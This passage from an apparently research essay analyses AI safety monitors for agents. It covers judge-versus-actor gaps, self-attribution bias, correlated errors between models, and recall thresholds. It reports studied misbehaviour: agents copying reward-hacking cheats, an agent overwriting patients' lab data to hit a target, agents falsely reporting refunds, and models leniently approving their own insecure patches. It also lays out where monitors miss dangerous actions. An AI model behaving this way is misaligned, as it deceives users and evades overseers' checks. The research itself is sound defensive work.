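The argument for imperfect monitors assumes that, apart from the burden of using it, a monitor can't make things worse. But some safeguards in the same tests left more harm than having no approval step. For example, YoloFS lets commands run, then shows the agent what changed so it can undo the changes. With YoloFS, 21.2% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% without it. The difference is about ten tasks in 682, which could be chance.

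The result for another safeguard, TS-Guard, is harder to dismiss. On 102 tasks that hid the harmful behavior inside a tool, the agent did harm in 73 with no approval and in 96 with TS-Guard. TS-Guard blocked the harmful command in only 9 tasks, so it had little chance to help, but that doesn't explain the 23 extra failures. With TS-Guard, the agent avoided fewer harms by itself, and it isn't clear why.

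**People may watch less closely.** This effect, called *complacency*, is well known from older kinds of automation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites work by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found it in both experts and novices and found that training does little to remove it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues observed 36 people completing programming tasks with a coding agent. People readily noticed defects in the agent's code that made the automated checks fail, but they often missed defects that passed the checks and remained highly confident. Defects that pass checks are also harder to find, and no group worked without the checks, so the study can't show how much the passing result itself made people less careful.

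Complacency matters far more when the person using the monitor was careful without it. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of dangerous actions and a monitor catches 83%. If their misses are independent, together they catch about 99%. If the reviewer then becomes complacent, the pair does worse than the reviewer did alone once the reviewer's own rate falls below about 71%, or sooner if the two tend to miss the same actions. For a hurried user who catches 13.6% alone, the monitor is an improvement even if the user stops reading altogether, because it still catches 83%.

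**People may lose the skill to check.** Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes actions by hand assumes users can still do so after months in auto mode. The closest measurements come from colonoscopy, where AI systems mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, when working without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before their centers introduced AI and 22.4% in the three months after.

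That study had no control group. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out to Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI was introduced, so a heavier workload may have caused the drop.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after. Their odds of finding one afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that range, but the two studies counted different kinds of growth. Inexperienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the three with the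 lowest initial rates did few of the later colonoscopies, and the gain disappeared once the analysis adjusted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. Loss of skill within a few months is therefore possible but not established, and neither study involved people checking an AI agent's actions.

**The agent may do more.** Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. If they also run 25% more actions, the monitor has to cut harm per action by at least a fifth to keep total harm from rising. It easily does so if it replaces the hurried testers. In the 682-task comparison, it cut the share of harmful outcomes by a quarter, so total harm would fall by only about 6%. The extra work also has value, so a user may reasonably accept more total harm to get it.

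**Other agents may learn from the verdict.** Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognized the test and returned the expected answer. The instructions forbade this, but agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Many agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

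In one experiment, the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, ran both the agents doing the task and a reviewer that judged each submission before it appeared in the record. The reviewer was an excellent monitor by the usual measure, approving only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of 172 agents (34%) cheated too after seeing a cheat in the record, even though nearly all of those cheats were labeled rejected.

The rejection probably did some good. In a separate experiment, 54 of 84 agents (64%) cheated when the record showed a cheat with no verdict. But the reviewer left the working cheat in the record, and every honest solution failed the faulty test, so an agent reading the record learned how to pass. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading.

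Approving a cheat did more damage than giving no verdict. In one experiment, an honest teammate posted a warning that identified the faulty test and the rule. Among agents who got the warning, 20% cheated when the cheat carried no label, and 82% cheated when the record labeled it accepted. Correcting the mistake later helped only partly. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Automated tests assigned these labels, but an AI monitor's approval could have the same effect wherever other agents can see it. A bad action that the monitor missed would then cause more than its own direct damage, and a team with a monitor that sometimes approves cheats could end up cheating more than a team with no monitor.

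How much this happens depends on the actor. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases, and every time it reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat.

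## Why results in one role do not predict the other

Vaid's reviewer caught nearly every cheat, yet about a third of the agents running on the same model cheated after seeing a cheat. Somebody who had tested the model only as a reviewer would have expected much better behavior from the agents. That expectation assumes a model has one level of safety, which a test in either role would reveal. If that were true, a developer could use a test in one role to estimate how a model would do in the other, or at least to tell which of two models would do better.

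The reviewer and the agents in that experiment had different tasks and instructions, so the role may not explain the whole difference in results. *SameFact*, by Chen and colleagues, is a better-controlled test because it keeps the situation fixed and changes only the question the model has to answer.

### One fact, three ways of asking

Chen and colleagues wrote 300 pairs of situations in which an agent is about to take an action. Both situations in a pair have the same task, earlier observations and proposed command, but they differ in a single fact that makes the action safe or unsafe. For example, when an agent is about to send data to an outside recipient, the transfer rule includes delivery to that recipient only in the safe version. There are 75 pairs for each of four kinds of fact: whether somebody authorized the action, whether a rule permits it, what effect it would have, and whether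 it stays within the agreed purpose or audience.

Six models responded to every situation under three conditions. As a judge, the model answered ALLOW or BLOCK. In the other two conditions, it played the agent. At a checkpoint, it could either issue the proposed command or stop. With a free choice, it could issue the command, do something else or finish. The researchers recorded the model's first response and never ran any command.

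The *sensitivity* score is how much the single fact changes the response. For verdicts, it is the share of unsafe versions the model blocks minus the share of safe versions it blocks. For the two agent settings, it is the share of safe versions in which the model issues the command minus the share of unsafe versions in which it does. A model that ignores the fact scores 0, and a model whose response depends entirely on the fact scores 100. Because of the subtraction, a judge that blocks everything also scores 0.

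As a judge, Qwen3.8-27B blocked 74.2% of unsafe versions and 1.0% of safe ones, so its sensitivity was 73.2 points. When it was free to choose, it issued the command in every safe version but also in 58.0% of unsafe ones, so its sensitivity fell to 42.0 points.

| Model | Sensitivity: verdict | Sensitivity: issue or stop | Sensitivity: free choice | Unsafe actions blocked as judge | Unsafe actions taken with a free choice |
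|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 42.0 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 70.6 | 46.0 | 40.1 | 72.5% | 59.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 58.8 | 36.1 | 1.7 | 59.4% | 98.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54.8 | 27.9 | 19.6 | 56.0% | 74.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 53.9 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.9% | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.8 | 40.9 | 10.8 | 53.3% | 89.2% |

Sensitivity fell by a different proportion in each model, so a developer can't account for the drop by applying the same correction to every model. GLM's sensitivity fell from 58.8 points to 1.7, which took it from third place as a judge to last place as an agent. Mistral lost much less and rose from fifth to third.

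The drop also depends on the kind of fact. When an explicit rule forbade the action, Qwen's sensitivity fell only from 94.5 to 79.6, while DeepSeek's fell from 88.3 to 5.8. Six models and four kinds of fact give 24 combinations, which can be ranked by sensitivity in each setting. The Spearman correlation between two rankings is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.817 between verdicts and the issue-or-stop setting, but only 0.470 between verdicts and free choice. In about a third of all pairs of combinations, the one with the higher sensitivity in verdicts had the lower sensitivity in free choice. Verdicts therefore give some information about actions, but a developer who compared verdicts to choose the better agent would often choose the wrong one.

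A follow-up experiment varied the agent settings. Telling the model that its response was only a decision and that no tool would run raised sensitivity in all six models, by 8.4 to 29.3 points. A test that pauses an agent and tells it that nothing will run may therefore make it look more careful than it is in actual use. Allowing the model only to run the proposed command or stop had no consistent effect. On average, this restriction raised DeepSeek's sensitivity by 20.4 points and lowered Gemma's by 6.3, even though models given other options chose them in only 111 of the experiment's 43,200 responses.

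The 98.3% for GLM does not estimate how often it would do something unsafe in ordinary work, because the prompt showed the model a ready-made command and told it to issue that command if it was the correct next step. A working agent has to come up with the command itself. Some pairs were also debatable. Two people checked 120 of them, and both passed 105 on every criterion. Their most common doubt was whether the unsafe version was clearly unsafe. Debatable pairs may lower all the scores, but they can't easily explain the drop between settings, because every setting used the same pairs.

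### Whether the judgment controls the action

A model might take an action it can recognize as dangerous because the information about the danger fades before it acts, or because the information remains but has little influence. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Says Block, Still Acts*, which tested three open-weight models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. They used simulated tasks in which the proposed action would work but a policy forbade it. In the 60 tasks set aside for testing, Gemma 3 gave the correct verdict but still preferred the forbidden action in all 60, Mistral in 35 and Qwen3 in 16.

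While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, layer by layer. The researchers recorded a model's activations while it was judging an action and used them to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that looked for a pattern separating permitted actions from forbidden ones. They then applied the same probe, without retraining it, to activations from the moment when the model was choosing an action. On kinds of task the probe had never seen, it reached an AUROC of 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral, where guessing would give 0.5. These figures are for each model's best layer, so they somewhat overstate the probe's performance, but the activations clearly still contained the safety information when the models were choosing an action.

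A probe can't show whether the model uses that information. To test this, the researchers changed the activations directly, a method known as *steering*. They found a change that reliably pushed the model's verdict toward BLOCK, applied it while the model was choosing an action, and measured how far the preference for the forbidden action moved. They then compared this with an equally strong change derived from the action choice itself. The effect of the verdict-based change was only 2.1% as large in Qwen, 3.6% in Gemma and 1.0% in Mistral, and in Gemma it slightly favored the forbidden action.

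Some other way of altering the judgment might carry over to the action. The researchers tried one alternative, replacing the activations just before the verdict with those from a matching task where the policy allowed the action. As long as the written verdict stayed the same, the later action preference hardly changed. All of these measurements are of the probability the model assigned to each listed action, not of actions it carried out.

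Writing the word BLOCK into the prompt shifted all three models strongly away from the forbidden action, although the internal state that produces such verdicts had little effect. This response to written verdicts may be part of why a separate monitor can help an agent that runs on the same weights. When OpenAI's Auto-review denies an action, for example, the agent receives the denial and the reasons as text.

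### Goals that outweigh a recognized harm

*SameFact* gave its agents ordinary tasks, with no reward for breaking a rule. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) put models in the role of a manager with a target to meet. In one scenario, the model must choose between raising a farm's crop yield with a method that causes minor injuries among the workers and accepting a lower yield. In a control set, meeting the target damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture.

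The researchers also asked the models which option was more harmful to humans, on a scale where 1 means the option that meets the target is much more harmful and 4 means no difference. People's average rating was 2.14.

| Model | Harm rating | Chose the harmless option | Met the target when only objects were at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 1.07 | 6.9% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.46 | 56.0% | 84.6% |
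| Qwen-3-32B | 1.52 | 20.5% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 1.83 | 87.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o | 2.49 | 44.1% | 97.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.99 | 95.9% | 12.9% |

Qwen-3-8B rated the harm most severely but avoided it least, while Sonnet 4 gave the mildest ratings and avoided it most. A developer who chose the model with the most severe harm ratings as an actor would have picked the worst one. But Sonnet 4 also gave up its target in most cases where only objects were at risk, so part of its good score came from avoiding damage of any kind.

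The choices also depended on the prompt. When the researchers added an instruction that nothing mattered except the goal, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of harmless choices fell from 56.0% to 0.7%, while Sonnet 4's fell by about six points. A score from one prompt may therefore not hold under another, even for the same role. The scenarios were synthetic and offered only two options, so a model couldn't propose a third that met the target without hurting anyone.

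Newer models show a similar pattern on longer tasks. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025, since updated with 2026 models) gave agents up to 50 steps to reach a performance target. In one task, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. An agent running on MiniMax-M2.7 called the other 25 patients' lab results data entry errors and overwrote them.

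The researchers later asked each model to judge its own runs. GPT-5.5 had seriously broken the rules in 17 of 80 runs and called 14 of those 17 unethical. Grok 4.20 had seriously broken them in 49 of 78 runs and called 46 of those 49 unethical. By this measure, Grok was among the best at recognizing misconduct, yet it misbehaved more than any of the other eleven models. A model judging a finished run has an advantage over one deciding what to do next, because it can see everything that happened. Models may also judge their own actions leniently, which would make these recognition rates too low.

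Claude Opus 4.7 broke the rules in none of its 80 runs. There was no misconduct for it to recognize, so the test can't show how closely its judgment matches its actions. The test does show that a wide gap between them is not inevitable.

A model's words can contradict its actions even within one run. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models on requests for protected information such as patient records. In some runs, the model called the tool that fetched the records, then refused the request in its final message. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt told the model to check that an action was authorized before taking it.

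*RAIL Guard* (2026) found this only 0.1% of the time with models from mid-2026. Newer models may be more consistent, or the scenarios may have made the difference between safe and unsafe more obvious. But the agents still made unsafe calls in 10.6% of cases, without claiming to refuse.

### Capable models that judge poorly

A strong actor may also be a weak monitor. In *OpenAgentSafety*, Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) let agents use real browsers, files and command lines inside a sandbox, and had GPT-4.1 check the records for unsafe behavior. Two experts labeled 71.7% of a sample of GPT-4o's runs unsafe, while GPT-4.1 labeled only 35.9% unsafe.

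GPT-4.1 often missed cases in which the agent called tools to do something unsafe without writing that it would. It also treated login errors and failed tool calls as signs that the agent had never reached the dangerous part of the task. Excluding runs where the experts agreed that the agent had not reached that part, the experts labeled 90.4% of runs unsafe and GPT-4.1 labeled 45.2% unsafe, so its recall was at most about one half.

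A much smaller judge, which other researchers had trained for this job, disagreed with the experts on 26% of runs, compared with 39% for GPT-4.1. A judge that labeled every run unsafe would have disagreed on 28%, so the smaller judge did only slightly better than that. GPT-4.1 didn't do these tasks itself, so the study doesn't compare the model's judgment with its behavior.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) includes one model as both monitor and actor. It covers 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by agents from eight model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents completed 82% of their tasks. In 616 of the 1,730 failures, the agent told the customer that it had done something, such as issuing a refund, when the database showed that it hadn't.

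Five models then judged whether the agents had finished their tasks. The best judge, Sonnet 4.5, had an AUROC of 0.64 for telling false successes from real ones, and it did no better when Advani gave it the full task specification. The judges tended to believe a confident closing message regardless of what had happened. A simple word-count classifier trained on labeled conversations reached about 0.83 on new tasks. Its AUROC fell below 0.70 when Advani moved it from airline tasks to retail ones or the reverse, so much of what it learned may have been specific to each setting.

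Advani also reports that when each method flagged 10% of conversations, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the two were tested on different proportions of false successes. The published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test cases and about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge could catch only about 22% of them by flagging 10% of conversations. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so comparing the AUROC scores, 0.64 against 0.83, is fairer.

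If poor monitoring were only a lack of general ability, better models would fix it. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested nine models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on whether a chatbot had leaked one customer's data to another. Xu first worked out how well any monitor could do. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks it blocks and the share of clean responses it approves, can't exceed

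**½ + ½·TV**

The total variation distance (TV) between leaks and clean responses is 0 when they are statistically indistinguishable and 1 when they never overlap. At 0, even a perfect monitor can only guess, and all nine models scored about 50%.

At 1, the leaks were obvious. A customer who asked for a delivery address might get a blood type instead. A 20-line program caught every such leak without a false alarm, but the nine models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. Xu detected no link between a model's capability and how far it fell short (correlation 0.15, p = 0.71), though a test with only nine models could have detected only a very strong one.

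Adding a one-sentence instruction to the monitor's prompt to check whether the value was of the right kind raised the average of seven models from 58.9% to 83.8%. The models knew enough to spot a blood type in an address field but mostly didn't apply that knowledge until told what to check. When TV was 0, the instruction made no difference, as the formula predicts.

The same model can also pass or fail a monitoring criterion depending on its prompt and the records it can see, neither of which appears in a test of the model as an actor. Six of the models averaged 68.2% when they could see the customer's true stored value, and all six scored 100% when they also had a rule for comparing it with the response. The leaks were synthetic and the models were old by late 2026, so newer monitors may need less help.

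### What would have to hold for results to transfer

The closest comparisons, *SameFact* and *Says Block, Still Acts*, mostly tested mid-sized open-weight models on simulated tasks and examined only the first action. Li and colleagues tested larger models on longer tasks, but their models judged finished runs, so the monitor and the actor had different information. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, whose judgments and actions may agree more closely.

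A model's results as a monitor predict how it acts only if it has the same relevant facts in both roles. In Claude Code it often doesn't, because the monitor can't see most of what the agent's tools return. Those facts must also influence the model's actions as strongly as its verdicts, even when breaking a rule would help it reach its goal. This must hold for each kind of danger, since DeepSeek's average hides how little an explicit rule affected its actions. A developer could check these conditions with matched pairs, but only by testing the model in both roles.

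Even then, recall would not give the actor's base rate, which also depends on how often its work offers an unsafe shortcut.

If a model's two roles agreed perfectly, so that it never took an action it would judge unsafe, a copy of it with the same information would approve every dangerous action it took. In *SameFact*, GLM took 98.3% of the unsafe actions as an agent and blocked 59.4% of them as a judge, so it must have done both for at least 57.7% of them. A GLM monitor would therefore have caught more than half of the unsafe actions that a GLM agent took in that test, because the agent did things that the same model could recognize as unsafe when judging.

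## When a model monitors its own actions

*Conditional recall* is recall measured only on the dangerous actions that the monitored actor produces. The share of unsafe actions that a GLM monitor would have caught therefore applies only to a GLM agent, and the figure might have been very different for another agent.

Suppose an actor attempts 100 dangerous actions in a million, each of which would do $10,000 of damage. A developer tests a monitor on dangerous actions from many different agents, and it catches 80% of them. If it also caught 80% of this actor's dangerous actions, 20 would get through and the harm would fall from $1,000,000 to $200,000. If it caught only 30%, 70 would get through and the harm would fall to $700,000. The monitor could still score 80% on the test in the second case if, for example, a tenth of the test set came from this actor and the monitor caught about 86% of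 the rest.

General accuracy is an even less reliable guide, because a monitor that approves everything can still score well on it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, therefore measured *verifier gain*, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. They tested 37 models on problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate checkers, but they were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they or a model in the same family had produced it. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked those of another family.

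Lu and colleagues suspect that strong models already check their work while solving a problem, without being asked. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that checks as it goes corrects the mistakes it can recognize, so most of the remaining mistakes are ones it can't recognize. If the same is true of dangerous actions, making an actor more careful lowers its base rate of dangerous actions but also lowers the conditional recall of the copy monitoring it.

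### How often both fail

Consider only situations that offer the actor a dangerous option. Let a be the share in which the actor takes it, and m the share in which the monitor would approve it. Harm requires both failures, and the probability of that is

**P(both fail) = a·m + Cov**

The product a·m is how often the actor and monitor would both fail if their failures were independent. The covariance, Cov, is how much the actual rate of joint failure exceeds that. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write it as ρ·√(a(1−a))·√(m(1−m)), where ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of failure. Dividing a·m + Cov by a gives the monitor's miss rate on this actor's failures, m + Cov/a, and conditional recall is 1 − (m + Cov/a).

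In the example, m is 20%. Suppose the actor takes the dangerous option in 10% of these situations. If the failures were independent, both would fail in 2% of situations. A conditional recall of 30% means both fail in 7%, so the covariance is five percentage points and ρ is about 0.42. At worst, the monitor approves every dangerous action the actor takes, and both fail in 10%.

When the actor rarely fails, a much smaller correlation has the same effect. If the actor takes the dangerous option in only 1% of situations, a ρ of 0.05 raises the monitor's miss rate from 20% to 40%.

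Anything that makes the same situations hard for both models raises the covariance. An actor may read "clean up old branches" as covering the shared server, and a copy of it may read the request the same way. Both may also lack the same fact or have picked up the same misconception in training. A monitor that never failed would have zero covariance with any actor. A general tendency to approve raises m, and so the product, even if the covariance stays the same. The gap between judging and acting helps the monitor, because a copy can object to things the actor did anyway.

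### The same action in a new conversation

A model may also be lenient because an action appears to be its own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Attribution Bias* with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on four coding and tool-use datasets. They kept the action the same and changed where it appeared. In the baseline, a user sent the action in a new conversation and asked the model to rate it. In the previous-turn format, the action was in the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked the model to rate it. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

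For one dataset, the models wrote patches (proposed code changes) for real software bugs and rated how correct the patches were. The projects' tests showed which patches worked. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99, meaning it rated a working patch above a broken one in 99 of 100 random pairs. The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. In both formats, ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, so the two became harder to tell apart.

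Another dataset tests something closer to a dangerous action. The researchers planted comments in the code, disguised as notes from its maintainers, that told the model to write something insecure. They kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed, so the monitor was tested on the actor's own failures, which measuring conditional recall requires. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve these patches when they appeared as its own work. At that ratio, a monitor that missed 10% of them in a new conversation would miss 50% when they appeared as its own work.

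The remaining datasets covered risky situations on a computer, such as phishing emails, and a simulated office in which an assistant could leak confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation and 0 when the leak was its own action. Reversals this large were infrequent, but they went toward leniency five to ten times as often as toward severity. Allowing a model to reason longer had no consistent effect.

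Hiding who wrote the patch would not fix this, because the ratings depended on whether the patch appeared in the model's own part of the conversation. In new conversations, the researchers told a model that it had written an insecure patch, told it that another model had, or didn't say who wrote it. Across these three cases, a given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale.

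The bias also mostly disappeared when another model had written the patch. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99, even in the two formats that presented them as Sonnet's own. That comparison changes the monitor as well as the author, but across all pairings of models, ratings rose mainly where a model judged its own work. A developer who tests a monitor on saved patches from other sources could therefore measure an AUROC of 0.99, use it to choose a threshold, and deploy a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92. Testing on material from other sources can still reveal the bias, since ratings also shifted in the phishing scenarios, which the models had not produced.

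The tasks were short, and the researchers provoked most of the dangerous actions, so the size of the bias in long working sessions is unknown. The models were also old by late 2026. But a simple remedy is to copy the action into a new conversation before asking about it. This takes more compute than a follow-up question, which can reuse computation the model has already done. A plot in the comments on *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, the researchers' online summary, indicates that models in a new conversation were hardly more lenient toward their own patches than toward other models'. The command monitors in Claude Code and Codex already run as separate calls, so they avoid the formats that did worst.

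### Errors that different models share

A copy of the model that reviews an action in a new conversation is somewhat less lenient, but it has no knowledge that the actor lacked. A different model might, though models from different developers share more mistakes than one might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models agreed on errors more often if they came from the same company and, on a leaderboard that recorded it, if they had the same base architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer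 to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

A model acting as a judge marks a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. Nine models then judged free-text answers from a large set of models. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges favored models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Mistakes also became more alike as models became more capable,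 so using another company's model as the monitor may provide less independence over time.

Gorbett and colleagues measured the effect of such a switch by testing 15 open-weight models from five families on true and false claims, using probes on the models' activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family.

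Gorbett and colleagues' probes were wrong on roughly a fifth of the claims, so the product of the two error rates was large regardless of how correlated the errors were. For an actor that rarely does anything dangerous, the product is small and the covariance matters relatively more, so a monitor from another model family could help more than these averages suggest. Both models also judged the same fixed claims. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model checks another's output, but they did not test this.

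Adding more monitors runs into the same difficulty. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they carry about as much information as k/(1+(k−1)φ) independent judges. The nine models had a φ of 0.39, so they carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, and on two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel.

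### Why the same model may still be the best choice

A developer who rules out the actor's own model as the monitor may have to use a weaker one. Trębacz and colleagues report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and at working out what the user wanted. If the strongest model available is already the actor, a copy of it could have the highest conditional recall despite the errors they share.

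In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, then review their own and each other's. The reviewer received the draft in a separate prompt, couldn't run it, and returned a final program.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
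| GPT-5.5 | none | – | – | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | none | – | – | 91.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 fixed nearly two thirds of its own failures, so a copy of the model that wrote a program can be a useful reviewer. Opus 4.7 fixed only 3 of its 10 failures, but the outside reviewer fixed no more and broke far more working programs. Part of this damage happened because the reviewer could rewrite programs, whereas a monitor that can only block actions could not break them this way. The number of fixes is also only a rough measure of recall, the share of failures a monitor catches, because a second attempt at a problem sometimes succeeds by luck.

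OpenAI's code reviewer, which shares its model with the code generator, shows a milder version of the same pattern. Trębacz and colleagues found that it caught a larger share of known bugs in human-written code than in code the generator had written. The gap might mean that the reviewer and generator share blind spots, or that bugs in the generator's code are harder to find. The reviewer was still useful. It commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot cleanly measure whether the model is learning to get around its own checks.

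Using both kinds of reviewer is another option. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code and text and then, in separate sessions, planted 150 errors in them. Two reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. A new conversation alone made no significant difference. Because the errors were planted rather than made by the writer while working, the results provide little evidence about conditional recall. Song also had no raw output to check the Opus reviews against.

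### Testing a monitor on its own actor

A developer choosing between a copy of the actor and a different model as the monitor has to compare their recall on that actor's failures. A different model that catches 50% of dangerous actions in general and 50% of this actor's is a better monitor for it than a copy that catches 80% in general but only 30% of this actor's, provided that the different model's false alarms cause no more disruption.

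The test cases have to come from the actor. The developer can run the actor on tasks that offer dangerous shortcuts, keep the runs in which it takes one, and pass those actions to each candidate monitor. The format should match actual use, including which facts the monitor receives and whose turn the action appears in. The actor's harmless actions should be tested too, because a monitor may raise more false alarms on one agent than on another. Auto-review's published recall, 90.3% on overeager actions and 99.3% on planted instructions, comes from synthetic cases, so it doesn't measure conditional recall. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions are closer to the cases needed, since its employees' own agents took them.

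A copy of the actor should not decide which actions count as dangerous. It would label the dangerous actions it fails to recognize as harmless, so the monitor's approvals of them would not count as errors. Measured recall could then approach 100% however many dangerous actions both had missed. People can supply the labels instead, or the developer can check what changed in the files or the database.

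When labels are scarce, developers could use a partial check from Gorbett and colleagues. A developer could ask two models separately whether the user authorized deleting the server branches and whether the user did not. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error, whichever answer is correct. In the models' text answers, these contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset, after the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes. The remaining shared errors were consistent, such as two models agreeing that the user had authorized a deletion when the user had not.

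## When safety depends on the monitor

A developer who has measured a monitor's recall on its own actor still has to decide whether that recall is high enough. That depends on whether the developer would run the actor without the monitor. If the actor is safe enough to run alone, the monitor is an *added monitor*, and anything it catches is a gain. If the developer would not run the actor without it, it is a *relied-upon monitor*, and every dangerous action it misses does harm that the developer would have avoided by not running the actor.

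In the earlier million-action example, the monitor saved $790,000 for a company that would have run the agent without it. For a company that would otherwise have left the agent off, running the agent with the monitor added $210,000 in losses, so deployment is worthwhile only if the agent's work is worth more than that.

### How many misses are tolerable

Suppose a company will tolerate one harmful action in 100,000. Call this rate T, and let a be the rate at which the actor attempts dangerous actions. The monitor's miss rate on those actions, m, then has to satisfy

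**m ≤ T/a**

An actor that attempts 1,000 dangerous actions per million needs a monitor that misses at most 1% of them, because the company tolerates only 10 harmful actions per million. An actor that attempts 10 per million meets that limit without a monitor. A monitor that misses half of that actor's dangerous actions is still useful, because it cuts harmful actions from 10 per million to 5.

| Dangerous actions attempted per million | Highest tolerable miss rate | Harmful actions per million at a 17% miss rate |
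|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 170 |
| 100 | 10% | 17 |
| 50 | 20% | 8.5 |
| 10 | 100% | 1.7 |

A monitor that misses 17% would pass only for actors that attempt fewer than about 59 dangerous actions per million.

The actor still needs its own criterion when safety depends on a monitor. If an update doubles the actor's dangerous attempts from 1,000 to 2,000 per million, a monitor that misses 1% of them lets through 20 per million, twice the limit, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

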